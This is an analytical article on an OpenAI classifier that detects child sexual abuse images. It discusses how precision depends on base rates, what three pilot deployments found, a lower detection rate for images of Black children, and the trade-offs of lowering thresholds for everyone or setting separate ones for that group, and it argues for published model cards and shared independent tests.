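OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on labelled images held out of training, and online, on images users had uploaded. In the online test, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the new classifier finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags, its precision is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times that of the existing tool.

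Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, and the new one flags 520, of which 200 are abusive. False alarms fall by 60%, from 800 to 320, and precision rises from 20% to 38%. Reviewers save time, and fewer innocent users have strangers looking at their pictures.

Raising the old tool's threshold would normally have made it miss more abuse, so the new classifier seems to have a better ROC curve. Its absolute precision can't be determined from the estimate, which fits a rise from 2% to 4% as well as one from 45% to 87%.

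The comparison also provides little evidence about abuse that both tools miss. In September 2025 OpenAI was checking uploads with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, though the comparison may have used a different tool. Two classifiers trained on similar case files could easily miss the same images.

### Precision in tests and in use

Precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, according to the model card. The main reason is the base rate, since abuse images are far rarer among uploads than in a test set. The table shows the precision of a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

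| Share of images that are abusive | Precision |
|---|---|
| Half, as in a balanced test set | 99.9% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 72% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% |

Hash matching lowers the base rate further if a platform runs it before the classifier, because it removes the known images. The false positive rate also depends on the harmless images, and will probably be higher on a site with many family beach photographs or a lot of adult pornography than on one that hosts pictures of furniture.

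Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports one result from each. At fal, which runs image and video generators for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

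The table shows that differences in base rate alone could produce precisions of 72% and 25%, but these results measure different things. The figure from fal covers only high-confidence flags, which should be right more often than flags near the threshold. A ban is a decision about a user, and a reviewer might confirm an image without banning anyone or ban someone for a lesser violation. SafetyKit's 90% is a recall, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Because a new customer can't use any of these figures as a forecast, it has to review a sample of its own flags, preferably in separate bands of scores, before choosing a threshold.

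### The gap for Black children

The classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images in the test set whose tags described the child as Black. For the other racial groups in the card, it flagged between 84.5% and 90.3%. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images of Black children and between 9.7% and 15.5% of the images of children from each other group, so an image of a Black child was between 2.5 and 4 times as likely to go undetected.

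Chance is unlikely to explain the low recall for images tagged as Black unless the sample was very small. Even with only 100 independent images, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 70%, far below the recall for other groups. But images from the same case resemble one another, so 100 images from a few cases would be weaker evidence than 100 from separate cases.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the finding holds only if the test set is realistic. They also object to the categories, because US racial labels don't measure what a person looks like. "Black" covers a wide range of skin tones, and the classifier might do much worse than 61.3% on some of them.

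The online comparison doesn't show whether the new classifier is an improvement for Black children. Two tools can find the same total number of abusive images while one finds more images of children in one group and fewer of those in another. Checking for this would require the old tool's results by group.

### How one threshold produces the gap

A fairly small difference in scores can produce a gap of this size. Suppose that abuse images of Black children have a median score of 0.64 and those of other children a median of 0.91, both well above a threshold of 0.5. Suppose also that the scores in each group, converted to logits, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Then 61% of the abuse images of Black children score above 0.5, compared with 87% of the others. The two curves are a little less than one standard deviation apart, but that puts a much larger share of the images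 of Black children below the threshold.

AUROC would barely reflect the difference in recall. If the logits of harmless images follow a similar curve centred on −6, AUROC is 0.990 for Black children and 0.998 for the others. Both values are high, but recall differs by 26 percentage points at the threshold in use.

This is the reverse of Perspective's errors with identity terms, where harmless comments scored too high.

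The cause is still unknown. The training data may contain too few images of Black children, or those images may be of poorer quality or less reliably labeled. The underlying image model may also represent darker skin less well, in which case training the final scoring layer on more examples would help only a little.

### Three possible remedies

An operator could lower the threshold for everyone, or only for images of Black children. OpenAI could also improve the classifier. With the same invented curves, the two changes of threshold have these effects:

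| Threshold | Recall, Black children | Recall, other children | False alarms per million harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 61% | 87% | 1,350 |
| 0.15 for everyone | 87% | 98% | 16,400 |
| 0.15 for Black children, 0.5 for others | 87% | 87% | 2,850 |

The last row assumes that a tenth of the harmless images show Black children.

Lowering the threshold for everyone is the simplest change. It finds more victims in every group and narrows the gap from 26 points to about 10, but it also produces twelve times as many false alarms, and someone has to review each one. A large company might be able to hire enough reviewers, but a small one might fall behind, leaving real cases waiting in the queue.

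Separate thresholds look far less burdensome, but the operator would need a second classifier to guess each child's race when the image arrives, even if the image doesn't show a face. If that classifier failed to recognize one in five Black children as Black, recall for Black children would be 82% instead of 87%. The system would also have to record the guessed race of people in millions of innocent photographs, which many users and some courts would probably find unacceptable. Adding separate thresholds for the youngest children would multiply the number of groups, and each group needs enough abuse images to set its threshold.

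Separate thresholds could also be unfair to Black families. In the table, harmless images of Black children score the same as other harmless images. A threshold of 0.15 for images of Black children would therefore flag 1.6% of the harmless ones, while the higher threshold for other images would flag 0.14%. Black families would face false alarms at more than ten times the rate of others. If harmless images of Black children instead scored lower, by the same amount as the abuse images, separate thresholds would give both groups the same false positive rate. Which case is true can't be determined from recall, so developers also need to publish false positive rates by group.

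Better training data could raise recall for Black children without causing more false alarms for anyone. It would also help the smallest platforms, which can't afford extra reviewers. But such data is hard to obtain because OpenAI depends on other organizations for its examples. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database and expect classifiers trained on similar material to perform differently. Testing OpenAI's classifier on such a collection could help show whether the gap comes from NCMEC's data or from the model.

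Retraining is the best long-term remedy, but it takes time, and the classifier is already in use. Until OpenAI has a better version, operators with spare review capacity have good reason to set a lower threshold than they would choose based on overall recall.

### What other vendors don't publish

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and say the company should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They expect other child-safety classifiers to have similar biases, since researchers have found such biases in text moderation and image filtering. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because no other developer publishes a model card for such a classifier.

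François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images in April 2026, and Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API accounted for most of the use that platforms had disclosed. A buyer typically can't find out whether a product was trained on real abuse images or combines nudity and age detectors, how often it misses AI-generated images, or how its errors vary with skin tone. As a result, safety teams set thresholds wrongly and assign reviewers badly, and some stop using the tools.

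François is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, and she co-wrote the later assessment with Rodriguez. That connection is a reason for some caution about their praise for the card. It matters less for their criticism of the racial gap, because that criticism is unfavorable to OpenAI.

One objection to model cards is that offenders could learn from them where detection is weak. François and colleagues reply that offenders discover weaknesses anyway, and that a platform that knows about a gap can cover it with other safeguards. This reply is strongest when only customers get the figures, since OpenAI already vets them. Publishing the figures is riskier, but it lets outsiders compare products and press for improvement. Rodriguez and colleagues note that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

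Companies also hesitate to publish first, since imperfect results look bad when no competitor has published any. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure set of test images. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results by group and type of image, without access to the images themselves. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests in its card, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of existing tools. A shared test would have to compare products at the same false positive rate.
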